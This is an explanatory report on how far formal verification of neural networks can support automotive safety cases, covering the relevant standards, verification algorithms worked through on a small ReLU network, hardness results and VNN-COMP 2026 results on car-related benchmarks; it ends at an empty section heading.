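# How far formal verification of neural networks can support safety cases in automotive software

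## Safety cases for cars that use neural networks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes it as an important product of safety work in the car industry, which approaches safety much as the aircraft, railway and nuclear industries do. A safety case lists the hazards, the goals for controlling each hazard, the detailed requirements that follow from those goals, and the results showing that the finished system meets the requirements.

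Many functions in modern cars depend on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples rather than from instructions written by a person. Formally verifying a network means computing a proof that a precisely stated property holds for every input in a mathematically described set, or finding an input that violates it. This report covers how much of the evidence in a car's safety case can come from such proofs.

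In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring its performance after release. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which described the rules shortly before their adoption, adds that they require a documented safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews. The standard for safety is a competent and careful human driver.

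### A small example: keeping the lane

The first step in supporting a claim that a car with automatic steering never leaves its lane is to tie the claim to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function is designed to work. Without that limit, the claim would cover black ice, roadworks and every speed the car can reach, and nobody could support it. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) gives usable figures for small steering networks in a driving simulator. The lane is 3.5 m wide, and the car is 2.164 m wide including mirrors and travels at 20 mph (8.94 m/s). A centred car therefore has (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m to spare on either side. The claim becomes that, at this speed and on such roads, the middle of the car never strays more than 0.668 m from the middle of the lane.

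That is still a statement about a car, whereas a steering network puts out angles. To get from one to the other, Ghalan and colleagues use a standard simplified model of a car's motion. A constant steering error makes the car's heading drift steadily, so the sideways offset grows with the square of time:

y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

Here v is the speed, T the time for which the error lasts, Δδ the steering error in radians and L the distance between the axles, 3.005 m in this car. With T at 1.85 seconds, a steering error of about 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees, uses up the whole 0.668 m. The sideways distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 mph the largest allowable error is only 0.21 degrees. The 1.85 seconds is the least certain number in the calculation, because the researchers fitted it to the point at which simulated cars began to leave the lane.

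A manufacturer might now divide the claim like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A steering error below 0.84 degrees, lasting 1.85 seconds, does not take the car out of its lane | The motion model, checked on a test track | 20 mph, 3.5 m lanes, good grip, a car that starts in the centre |
| The network's sustained steering error stays below that limit for every camera image within the ODD | Tests on recorded images, simulated laps, perhaps a proof | The images in the tests or the proof represent what the camera will meet |
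| Camera, computer and steering motor work, or the car detects the fault and stops safely | Fault analysis, hardware tests | Failure rates in service match the estimates |
| The car steers itself only inside its ODD | Tests of the checks on speed, location and weather | The car can recognise thick fog or worn markings |

The top claim depends on all four rows, and excellent evidence for one does not make up for a gap in another. If nobody thought of worn lane markings, a million successful tests on fresh paint leave the second row unsupported on an old road. A safety case must therefore also include an argument that the list of hazards and requirements is complete enough, which Salay and Czarnecki count among its necessary parts. This is arguably the hardest part to write, because the evidence has to concern things the engineers may have failed to imagine.

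### Where the networks are

Cars most commonly use neural networks for perception, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) note in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review written with Swedish vehicle makers, that most perception systems rely on front-facing cameras. Networks find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the images, and the later steps depend on these results. A prediction step estimates where the vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A planner then picks a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Any of these steps may use a network or conventional code. A UN working paper of August 2026, which the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs summarises, also lists uses beyond driving, namely assessing the driver and monitoring the vehicle, alongside perception,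 planning and motion control.

An end-to-end design replaces the separate modules with one network that takes in camera pixels and outputs a driving command, such as a steering angle. According to Ghalan and colleagues, supporters argue that training the whole system for good driving avoids the errors that build up when separately trained modules feed one another. Some recent designs train the whole system jointly but still expose intermediate results.

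The choice between separate modules and a single network matters a great deal for a safety case. An engineer can write separate claims for modules such as the pedestrian detector and the planner, and can inspect the data passed between them. A single network exposes only the relation between image and steering angle. That relation is easy to connect to the lane, as the one-line calculation above shows, but the engineer has no intermediate output that would show whether the network detected a cyclist.

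### Why ordinary software assurance fits them badly

Engineers usually develop conventional car software using the V model. On the left side of the V, they refine a safety goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then software requirements and finally code, checking each stage against the one before. On the right side, they test the individual parts and then the assembled system. This process lets anyone trace the reason for a given line of code back to a hazard.

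According to Salay and Czarnecki, a neural network breaks the trail in two places, the first of which is the specification. A complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian is hard to write because people learn such categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part. This is a large reason for using a network. Training examples cannot replace a specification, which covers a possibly infinite set of inputs. They are finite and may under-represent rare dangerous cases, and traffic may change after training ends. Khlaaf and Ryan write in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance on the University of York's website, that the design of a learning system fixes how it learns but not what it will learn.

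Reviewers also cannot read a trained network the way they read conventional code, where they can spot a wrong comparison. Borg and colleagues point out that a large network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and that no single weight corresponds to a requirement. They conclude that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both established practice for safety-critical car software, do not apply to such networks.

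Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the methods that ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, recommends for software would still be usable for neural networks. They gave double weight to the highly recommended methods.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

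Almost all the testing methods still work when software is unreadable, since a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs. About three quarters of the verification methods, which here include inspections and walkthroughs as well as formal methods, no longer work. A camera network usually has both problems at once. The two researchers did not score that combination, but the share of methods that still work can hardly exceed the lower figure in each column, which is about a quarter for verification and half for testing. The figures come from an August 2018 analysis, which predates the current edition of the standard, and they count methods without measuring how much each one contributes to safety. They do show that the problem affects more than a few clauses of the standard.

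### The four standards

Four documents shape most safety cases for cars that use neural networks. Three are from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and engineers refer to them by number because their titles all begin with "Road vehicles".

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as when a sensor fails or a programming error sends the wrong command. Engineers rate each hazard by how often the situation occurs, how well a driver could control it and how badly people could be hurt. The rating, from A to D, sets how rigorous the development has to be, with D the strictest. ISO's *Road vehicles* draft of Part 8 explicitly excludes nominal performance from its scope, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. The 2018 edition is still current, and the draft revision of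 Part 8 went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026.

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. A working camera may deliver a clear image of a pedestrian in an unusual costume, and a network free of software bugs may still miss the person. ISO 21448, the 2022 *Road vehicles* standard on the safety of the intended functionality, addresses hazards caused by inadequate specifications or poor system performance, as well as misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Most of the worrying failures of a perception network fall within its scope. The standard is in the early stages of revision, and ISO opened a study of a working draft on 3 July 2026.

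ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) specification on safety and artificial intelligence, adapts both to AI. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed universal requirements. Manufacturers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own project, with safety requirements for the AI parts, controls on the data, verification and testing, and measures that continue while the cars are on the road. The specification concentrates on machine learning in general and does not cover deep neural networks in detail. A full standard is meant to follow. In October 2026 ISO registered a project for general requirements in a new ISO 8800 series, whose later parts would deal with particular AI methods.

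UL 4600 starts from the safety case. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes it, describes it in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) as a standard for products that operate without human supervision. It gives the team long lists of topics that the argument should address, without prescribing a technology. According to its scope text, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, the lists are not exhaustive and meeting the requirements may not be enough. The latest published edition is the third, from March 2023. In April 2026 the committee was working on changes, including an annex with an example safety case, according to a meeting notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

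ISO 26262 deals mainly with the third row of the lane-keeping table, which covers broken parts. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are relevant to the second row, and UL 4600 concerns whether the rows together make a safety case.

### Why test driving cannot close the argument

Manufacturers can't practically rely on test driving alone to show that a car causes fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, because such accidents are rare. Ghalan and colleagues cite a 2016 calculation for an interstate on which one fatal accident occurs per 662 million km. To demonstrate an improvement on that rate at 5% significance, the car would need about 6.62 billion test kilometres. A hundred cars driving at 100 km/h day and night would take about 76 years to cover that distance.

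A distance of that size follows from elementary statistics. Over 6.62 billion km, a car as dangerous as the human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average. If such accidents occur independently, it has a 2.9% chance of having four or fewer, and a 6.7% chance of having five or fewer. The test car can therefore have at most four if the result is to be significant at 5%. Even a car that is twice as safe, with five expected, would fail this test more often than not. A car with no fatal accidents would still need about 2 billion km to reach the same significance level.

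Drawing on a similar study, Nidhi Kalra of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, told Automotive Fleet that developers "cannot drive their way to safety". Even with enough distance, the result would apply only to the software tested and the roads it drove on, and an update to the network can change its behaviour anywhere.

Simulated kilometres cost little, and a simulator can stage a near-collision a thousand times without hurting anyone. But it can run only a finite number of cases, while fog density, the height of the sun and the wear on lane markings vary continuously, so infinitely many settings lie between any two that a team has simulated. Engineers usually assume that a network that steers well at both settings will steer well in between. That assumption needs its own evidence, because a small change to an image can sharply change a network's response.

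A proof could provide it, because a proof covers every input in a set, not just the sampled ones. But it covers only what someone has managed to write down. In the lane-keeping case, no proof about the network will show that the steering motor works or that the tyres grip. The second row looks far more promising, since "for every image in this set, the steering error stays below this limit" already has the form of a provable property. Even there, somebody has to describe the images mathematically and define correct steering. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that this can work for perception, whose requirements they consider unsuited to formal constraints. They also find it unclear which claim in a safety case local robustness would support. This is the most commonly proved property, and it means that a network's answer stays the same in a small region around one given input. Ghalan and colleagues, who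 computed such guarantees for steering, regard them as one part of a safety case and no substitute for it. Which sub-claims could a proof about the network support, and what would the rest of the case have to establish before anyone could rely on that proof?

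## How a tool proves a property of a neural network

The claim in the second row of the lane-keeping table, that the steering error stays below a limit for every camera image within the ODD, has to become mathematics before a tool can work on it. Once training has ended, a network is a fixed function f. It takes a list of numbers x, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and returns a list of numbers f(x), such as a steering angle or one score for each type of road sign. An engineer picks an input set X and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property is then:

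for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

Tools usually search for a counterexample, meaning an x in X whose output falls outside Y, and the property holds if there is none (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). Many tools therefore print "unsat" (no such input exists) when the property holds, which a reader of a verification report can easily mistake for a failure.

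Many properties fit this form or a slight extension of it. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) give formulas for local robustness, fairness and the equivalence of two networks on a given input set. A carmaker that shrinks a network to fit the car's computer could use the equivalence formula to show that the small version picks the same road sign as the large one on that set. Recognising a pedestrian still does not fit the form, because it has no complete specification.

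A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. A ReLU is a common network operation that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1]

Let x be a scaled measurement of how far the car has drifted left, and y a scaled command to steer right. The command is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.5, and stays at 1 after that. Suppose the steering motor accepts commands up to 1.05, so the property to prove is y ≤ 1.05. Drawing the graph is enough to see that this holds, but a tool needs a method that also works on networks whose graphs nobody can draw.

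### Exact methods

A ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. Once the state of every ReLU is settled, the network is just a linear formula, and checking a linear property over a box of inputs is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Two ReLUs have four combinations of states:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to −0.5 | 0 |
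| on | off | −0.5 to 0.5 | x + 0.5, so at most 1 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| off | on | none | none |

The last combination is impossible because x would have to be below −0.5 and above 0.5 at once. The largest output in the table is 1, which proves the property. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Exact methods differ mainly in how they avoid checking every combination.

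Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over yes-or-no choices with a solver for arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an SMT solver for ReLU networks that extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. The solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when the repairs are not enough. Katz, Barrett and colleagues used it to prove several properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses a logic solver to choose the ReLU states and a linear program to check for contradictions. After a contradiction, the solver stores the few states responsible, such as "first off, second on"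 in the example, and never tries them together again.

A verifier can reuse these stored conflicts in later queries on the same network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* and made a verifier up to 1.9 times as fast. The reuse is valid only if the new query is at least as narrow as the old one, because a conflict found for one set of inputs still holds in any smaller set inside it but may not hold in a larger one.

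Mixed-integer programming hands the whole search to a general-purpose optimiser. Write z for the input of the first ReLU, which lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and g for its output. One extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records the state:

g ≥ 0, g ≥ z, g ≤ 1.5a, g ≤ z + 0.5(1 − a)

With a = 1 these conditions force g = z, and with a = 0 they force g = 0. The optimiser then looks for the largest y. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used this encoding on image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs. This was possible because most ReLUs are stable when the input set is a small region around one image, meaning that their inputs stay on one side of zero throughout the region. Stable ReLUs need no variable a. Computing the ranges of the ReLU inputs for all possible images, and restricting the images to the small region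 only afterwards, raised the average solving time on one network from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

### Bounds in place of exact answers

Often a tool does not need the exact maximum of y. If it can show with little computation that y never exceeds some number below 1.05, it has proved the property.

The method that takes the least computation is to propagate intervals through the network. The input of the first ReLU lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so its output lies in [0, 1.5]. The input of the second lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so its output lies in [0, 0.5]. Subtracting the smallest possible second output from the largest possible first output gives y ≤ 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the intervals don't record that both ReLU inputs depend on the same x. The first ReLU outputs 1.5 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5 rather than 0.

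Linear relaxation keeps that fact. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines in x, so that terms in x can cancel. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the first ReLU, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, and the line is 0.75(x + 1). The second ReLU enters with a minus sign, so an upper bound on y needs its lower line, α(x − 0.5). Together they give:

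y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − α(x − 0.5)

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value is at one end of [−1, 1]. At x = −1 it equals 1.5α, and at x = 1 it equals 1.5 − 0.5α. The larger of these two values is smallest when they are equal, which happens at α = 0.75 and gives a bound of 1.125.

A tool has to find that slope. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which uses a fixed rule that sets the slope to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. For the second ReLU in the example, u = 0.5 and l = −1.5, so the slope is 0 and the bound is 1.5, no better than with intervals. An older rule gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, here 0.25, and the bound is 1.375, so the best line for a single ReLU is not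 necessarily the best for the network.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore adjusted the slopes step by step with the gradient methods used to train networks, an approach called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the bound is still valid but may be less precise. For given ranges at the ReLUs, the best slopes give the same answer as a linear program that uses the upper line and both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, at once. In this example, that answer is also 1.125.

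If a may take any value from 0 to 1, the four conditions of the mixed-integer encoding describe the same triangle between those three lines. Constants that are larger than necessary make the triangle bigger. Using 1.5 for both limits of the first ReLU, instead of 0.5 and 1.5, raises the bound from 1.125 to 1.25. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes encodings of this type as compact but often weak once relaxed, which slows the optimiser down.

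In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output and substitutes one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its coefficient. The running time grows as a modest power of the network's size. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex could need several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a 300-neuron network. Reluplex finds the exact distance to the nearest counterexample, while CROWN finds only a distance within which there is none. CROWN's result may be enough for a safety claim with some margin.

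The bound of 1.125 is still above 1.05, so even the best single relaxation fails to prove a property that is true.

### Branch and bound

The tool can resolve this by splitting the input range at x = 0.5 and bounding y on each part separately. On the left part, from −1 to 0.5, the second ReLU is always off, so y equals the output of the first. The first ReLU has inputs between −0.5 and 1, so its upper line is (2/3)(x + 1), which is at most 1 on this part. On the right part both ReLUs are on, so neither needs a relaxation, and y = (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1 exactly. Both parts satisfy y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

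The cut doesn't have to be so well chosen. Halving the range at x = 0 gives bounds of 0.5 on the left and 1 on the right. The quality of the bounds matters more than the choice of cut. With intervals alone, a piece of width w in the right half gets the bound 1 + w, so the tool would have to cut [0.5, 1] into ten pieces of width 0.05 to prove what linear bounds prove with a single piece.

Branch and bound repeats these two steps, splitting every part whose bound is too weak, until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how alpha-beta-CROWN, a leading tool, applies this method to control systems. The tool first searches for a counterexample, using gradients to move many trial inputs towards a violation. If that fails, it computes one set of linear bounds,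 and it starts splitting only if those are inconclusive. It can split the input box along its longest side, or along the side with the largest product of length and slope in the linear bound. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of parts at once.

Splitting the input ranges works when a network has few inputs, such as a car's speed, offset and heading. Even a small grey camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and halving the range of each once would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ parts. For images, tools usually split on the state of a ReLU instead, with one branch for on and one for off.

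This method can fail to reach an answer, as Xu and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a tool splits on both ReLUs of the example but still lets x range over all of [−1, 1]. No input turns the first ReLU off and the second on, but in that branch the formula for y is 0.5 − x, which can be as large as 1.5. The tool has no ReLU left to split, so it cannot resolve the branch. Earlier work had usually assumed that branch and bound always reaches an answer. Xu and colleagues restored that guarantee by solving a linear program when a branch might be empty, and their tool still ran about 30 times as fast as a basic version that used linear programs throughout.

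*Beta-CROWN* (2021) did away with most of those calls by building the assumption into the bound. Take the branch with the first ReLU on and the second off, where y = x + 0.5. The branch assumes x ≤ 0.5, so the quantity β(0.5 − x) is never negative for β ≥ 0, and adding it to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid:

y ≤ x + 0.5 + β(0.5 − x)

With β = 1, the x cancels and the bound falls from 1.5 to 1. In the impossible branch, adjusting β can push the bound below any number, which shows that the branch contains no inputs. The method also helps when time runs out before the proof is finished. In the paper's experiments, branch and bound gave clearly better bounds than a single linear program.

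### What NP-completeness does and does not mean

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly for every large instance, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from by encoding a logic puzzle as a neural network. The puzzle has m conditions, each requiring that at least one of three statements holds. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable and four ReLUs for each condition, and its weights are set so that every satisfied condition adds 1/3 to the output. Inputs between 0 and 1 never score higher than the nearest true-or-false assignment, so the output can reach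 m/3 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that always decided quickly whether the output stays below m/3 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption, no exact tool is fast on average for every network, even after random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 on every weight. The difficulty is therefore not limited to networks whose weights happen to match exactly. Having few inputs helps only partly. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), related questions stay hard when researchers measure difficulty by the number of inputs, even for two-layer networks. This means the running time has to grow ever more steeply with network size as inputs are added.

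These results concern worst-case networks, and Soltanalian says the theorem does not make typical trained networks hard to verify. The experiments of Tjeng and colleagues are consistent with this, because difficulty depends mainly on how many ReLUs are unstable over the input set. If 20 of a network's 100,000 ReLUs are unstable, there are at most about a million combinations, which a tool can check. With 300 unstable ReLUs, verification may or may not be feasible, and engineers usually find out by running the tool. A team writing a safety case therefore can't promise in advance that every property on its list will get an answer, and should plan how to handle those that don't.

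### Why bounds loosen

The width of the input set has a direct effect, which the small network makes visible. Its true maximum is 1 for every range in this table:

| Range of x | Best linear bound on y | Interval bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| −10 to 10 | 5.51 | 10.5 |

On the narrowest range, both ReLUs are stable, so neither needs relaxing. As the range widens, the upper line moves away from the ReLU it bounds. For inputs between −w and w, the largest error is w/2, at zero, so doubling the width doubles the largest error. This is a major reason so many published proofs concern tiny changes to single images.

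Bounds get looser with depth because each layer's ranges are computed from those of the layer before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that lie in [−1, 1]. A layer computes their sum and their difference, each of which lies in [−2, 2]. If the next layer adds these two results, the x₂ terms cancel and the answer is 2x₁, which also lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic treats the two results as independent and gives [−4, 4]. After ten such layers, the true range is [−32, 32] and the interval range is [−1024, 1024]. Linear bounds are exact here because the example has no ReLUs. With ReLUs between the layers, every layer adds relaxation error, and the wider ranges make more of the later ReLUs unstable.

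The same researchers measured how this loss grows with depth when some of CROWN's intermediate bounds are replaced with intervals, which they did to spread a network over two graphics processors. In competition networks 256 neurons wide, the output bounds shifted by a negligible amount with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four, and by up to 792 with six. The bounds remained valid, but a bound that is off by 792 is unlikely to be tight enough to prove a property an engineer needs.

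### Reading the verdict

| Verdict | What the tool has established | What an assessor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | No input in the set breaks the property | Use it as evidence about that network and that set |
| Counterexample | One particular input breaks the property | Run the network on the input to confirm, then ask whether a car could meet it |
| Unknown | Nothing either way | Treat the property as unsupported, or try more time, better bounds or a smaller set |

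A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete on their own. Soundness matters far more to an assessor, because an incomplete tool leaves some properties undecided, which everyone can see, while an unsound tool may report a proof of something false. Even if a method is sound on paper, rounding errors or programming bugs can make the tool unsound in practice.

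Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some of its queries. An assessor should therefore ask what share of the properties the tool decided within the limit, and whether the summary counts the undecided ones separately. The separate count matters because the phrase "no counterexample found" covers both proved and unknown results, and only the proved ones support the claim.

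A property that a tool reports as "unknown" may be true or false, so the result should not be read as "probably fine". In the small network, the single linear bound of 1.125 leaves both y ≤ 1.05 and y ≤ 0.95 undecided. The first property is true, but the second is false for every x from 0.5 upwards, which is a quarter of the input range.

When a tool returns "unknown" for one property, it can sometimes still prove a weaker one. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example in which a disturbed image of a road sign scores between 1 and 3 for "stop" and between 2 and 4 for "yield". The ranges overlap, so the tool cannot prove which sign the network will choose. But if every other sign scores lower, the tool has proved that the network will choose one of these two, which the paper groups together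 as critical safety signs. That could support a claim that the car never mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but not a claim that the car stops. Whether the weaker claim is enough depends on the hazard analysis.

### What the proof is about

Even a perfect proof covers only the function, input set and output set that somebody wrote down. A network that always outputs 0 also satisfies y ≤ 1.05, but it would never steer. The example network outputs 0 whenever x is below −0.5, where the car has drifted far to the right and presumably ought to steer left. The proof cannot reveal this because the property does not require any steering there. The proof also does not cover values outside the input set, such as x = 1.2, which a badly calibrated sensor might deliver.

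A proof applies only to the exact weights it was made for, so it does not cover the network after retraining. An engineer might want a single proof that covers all small changes to the weights, but that is a harder problem. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), even networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed, become difficult to verify when the weights are uncertain, however small the uncertainty.

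Because perception tasks lack a full specification, researchers usually prove local robustness around images that people have labelled. Ehlers proposed something similar in 2017, using "safety case" more narrowly than the car industry does, to mean a set of conditions and the output they require. Tjeng and colleagues completed this kind of verification for one classifier of handwritten digits. They allowed every pixel to change by up to a tenth of its full range, and found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and a proof of robustness for all the others.

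Suppose a carmaker achieved the same for 10,000 road images, with a proof for each. The proofs would not cover any image outside those 10,000 regions, and the camera's next frame may fall outside them. When the car moves slightly, the edge of a lane marking shifts by a pixel, and that pixel changes from dark asphalt to white paint, a much larger change than such proofs normally allow. Any conclusion about new images would be a statistical inference from a sample, as with ordinary test results, and would depend on how well the 10,000 images represent the ODD.

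The proof also takes the labels as given. If someone has labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian, a proof of robustness around that image shows that the network wrongly answers "pedestrian" throughout the region.

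## What tool competitions show about network size and reliable verdicts

A carmaker that wants to estimate how many of its properties a tool will prove or disprove can start with the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which researchers have held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) gives results for 13 tools. The previous edition had seven, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025).

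Each instance in the competition consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which are meant to add up to no more than six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the 13 teams chose a machine whose graphics processor has 24 GB of memory.

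A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and no answer scores zero. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100 for it, and the others get a proportional share. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in 2026, and an extended track had six more with 245. These are the regular-track results for eight of the tools:

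| Tool | Place | Proved | Counterexample found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 13 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound tool described in the previous section, has now won every year since 2021. It decided 94% of the instances. Vibecheck decided 92%, and its origin is unusual. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines known methods, such as linear bounds and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its makers think may be new.

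Both figures come from specialists who had prepared their tools for these benchmarks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple partly to find out how well an engineer without that expertise would do. SuperSimple searches briefly for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if they are too loose. It decided 46% of the instances.

### The benchmarks closest to cars

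Four benchmarks concern tasks that a car performs. Each cell in the table gives the number of instances proved, refuted by a counterexample and left undecided, in that order. A dash means the tool has no results listed. The competition does not distinguish between timeouts, crashes and "unknown" answers, so "undecided" covers all three. No tool in the table received a penalty on these benchmarks.

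| Tool | Traffic signs (45) | YOLO (72) | CCTSDB (39) | Cruise control (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 / 36 / 9 | 66 / 0 / 6 | 11 / 28 / 0 | 34 / 16 / 0 |
| Vibecheck | 0 / 22 / 23 | 64 / 0 / 8 | 11 / 28 / 0 | 32 / 17 / 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 / 1 / 44 | 50 / 0 / 22 | 11 / 28 / 0 | 32 / 17 / 1 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 64 / 0 / 8 | – | – |
| NNV | – | – | 11 / 28 / 0 | 18 / 1 / 31 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 23 / 16 / 11 |
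| SuperSimple | – | 8 / 0 / 64 | – | – |

The traffic-sign benchmark has three binarised networks, in which almost every weight is +1 or −1 so that the network can run on cheap, low-power hardware. They have 0.9 to 1.8 million weights and take images of 30 by 30 to 64 by 64 pixels. For three test images per network, the tools had up to eight minutes to prove that the answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 brightness steps, presumably out of 255.

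No tool proved a single instance. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 and left nine undecided. These nine are probably the instances that allow a change of only one step, because there are also nine of those, and undecided entries such as numbers 30, 35 and 40 are five apart in the published list. If so, all nine test images have a misread version in which no pixel differs by more than three steps, about 1% of the brightness range. This weakness can't be seen from the largest network's accuracy, which is 96.45% on German test signs. The tools find these images by searching for them, so an engineer would still have to ask whether a camera could ever produce one.

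YOLO is a family of detectors that find all the objects in an image in one pass. The competition version takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its proposers replaced the main part of the original YOLOv2 network with a much smaller one to make verification simpler. The network divides the image into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each. An instance counts as proved if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, most of them in little more than two seconds each.

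This is encouraging for a claim that the detector does not lose an object it has already found. But the property does not constrain the other boxes. A detector that finds the pedestrian and also reports five cars that do not exist would satisfy it, and such false detections can make the vehicle brake hard on a motorway.

Four tools decided all 39 instances of CCTSDB, a benchmark named after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset. The new cruise control benchmark has one network and uses the latest version of the competition's property language, which can express nonlinear conditions. The organisers had not obtained a description of either benchmark when they published their report. The counts therefore show that the tools can handle these files, but a safety engineer could not tell from them what has been proved about a car.

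### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

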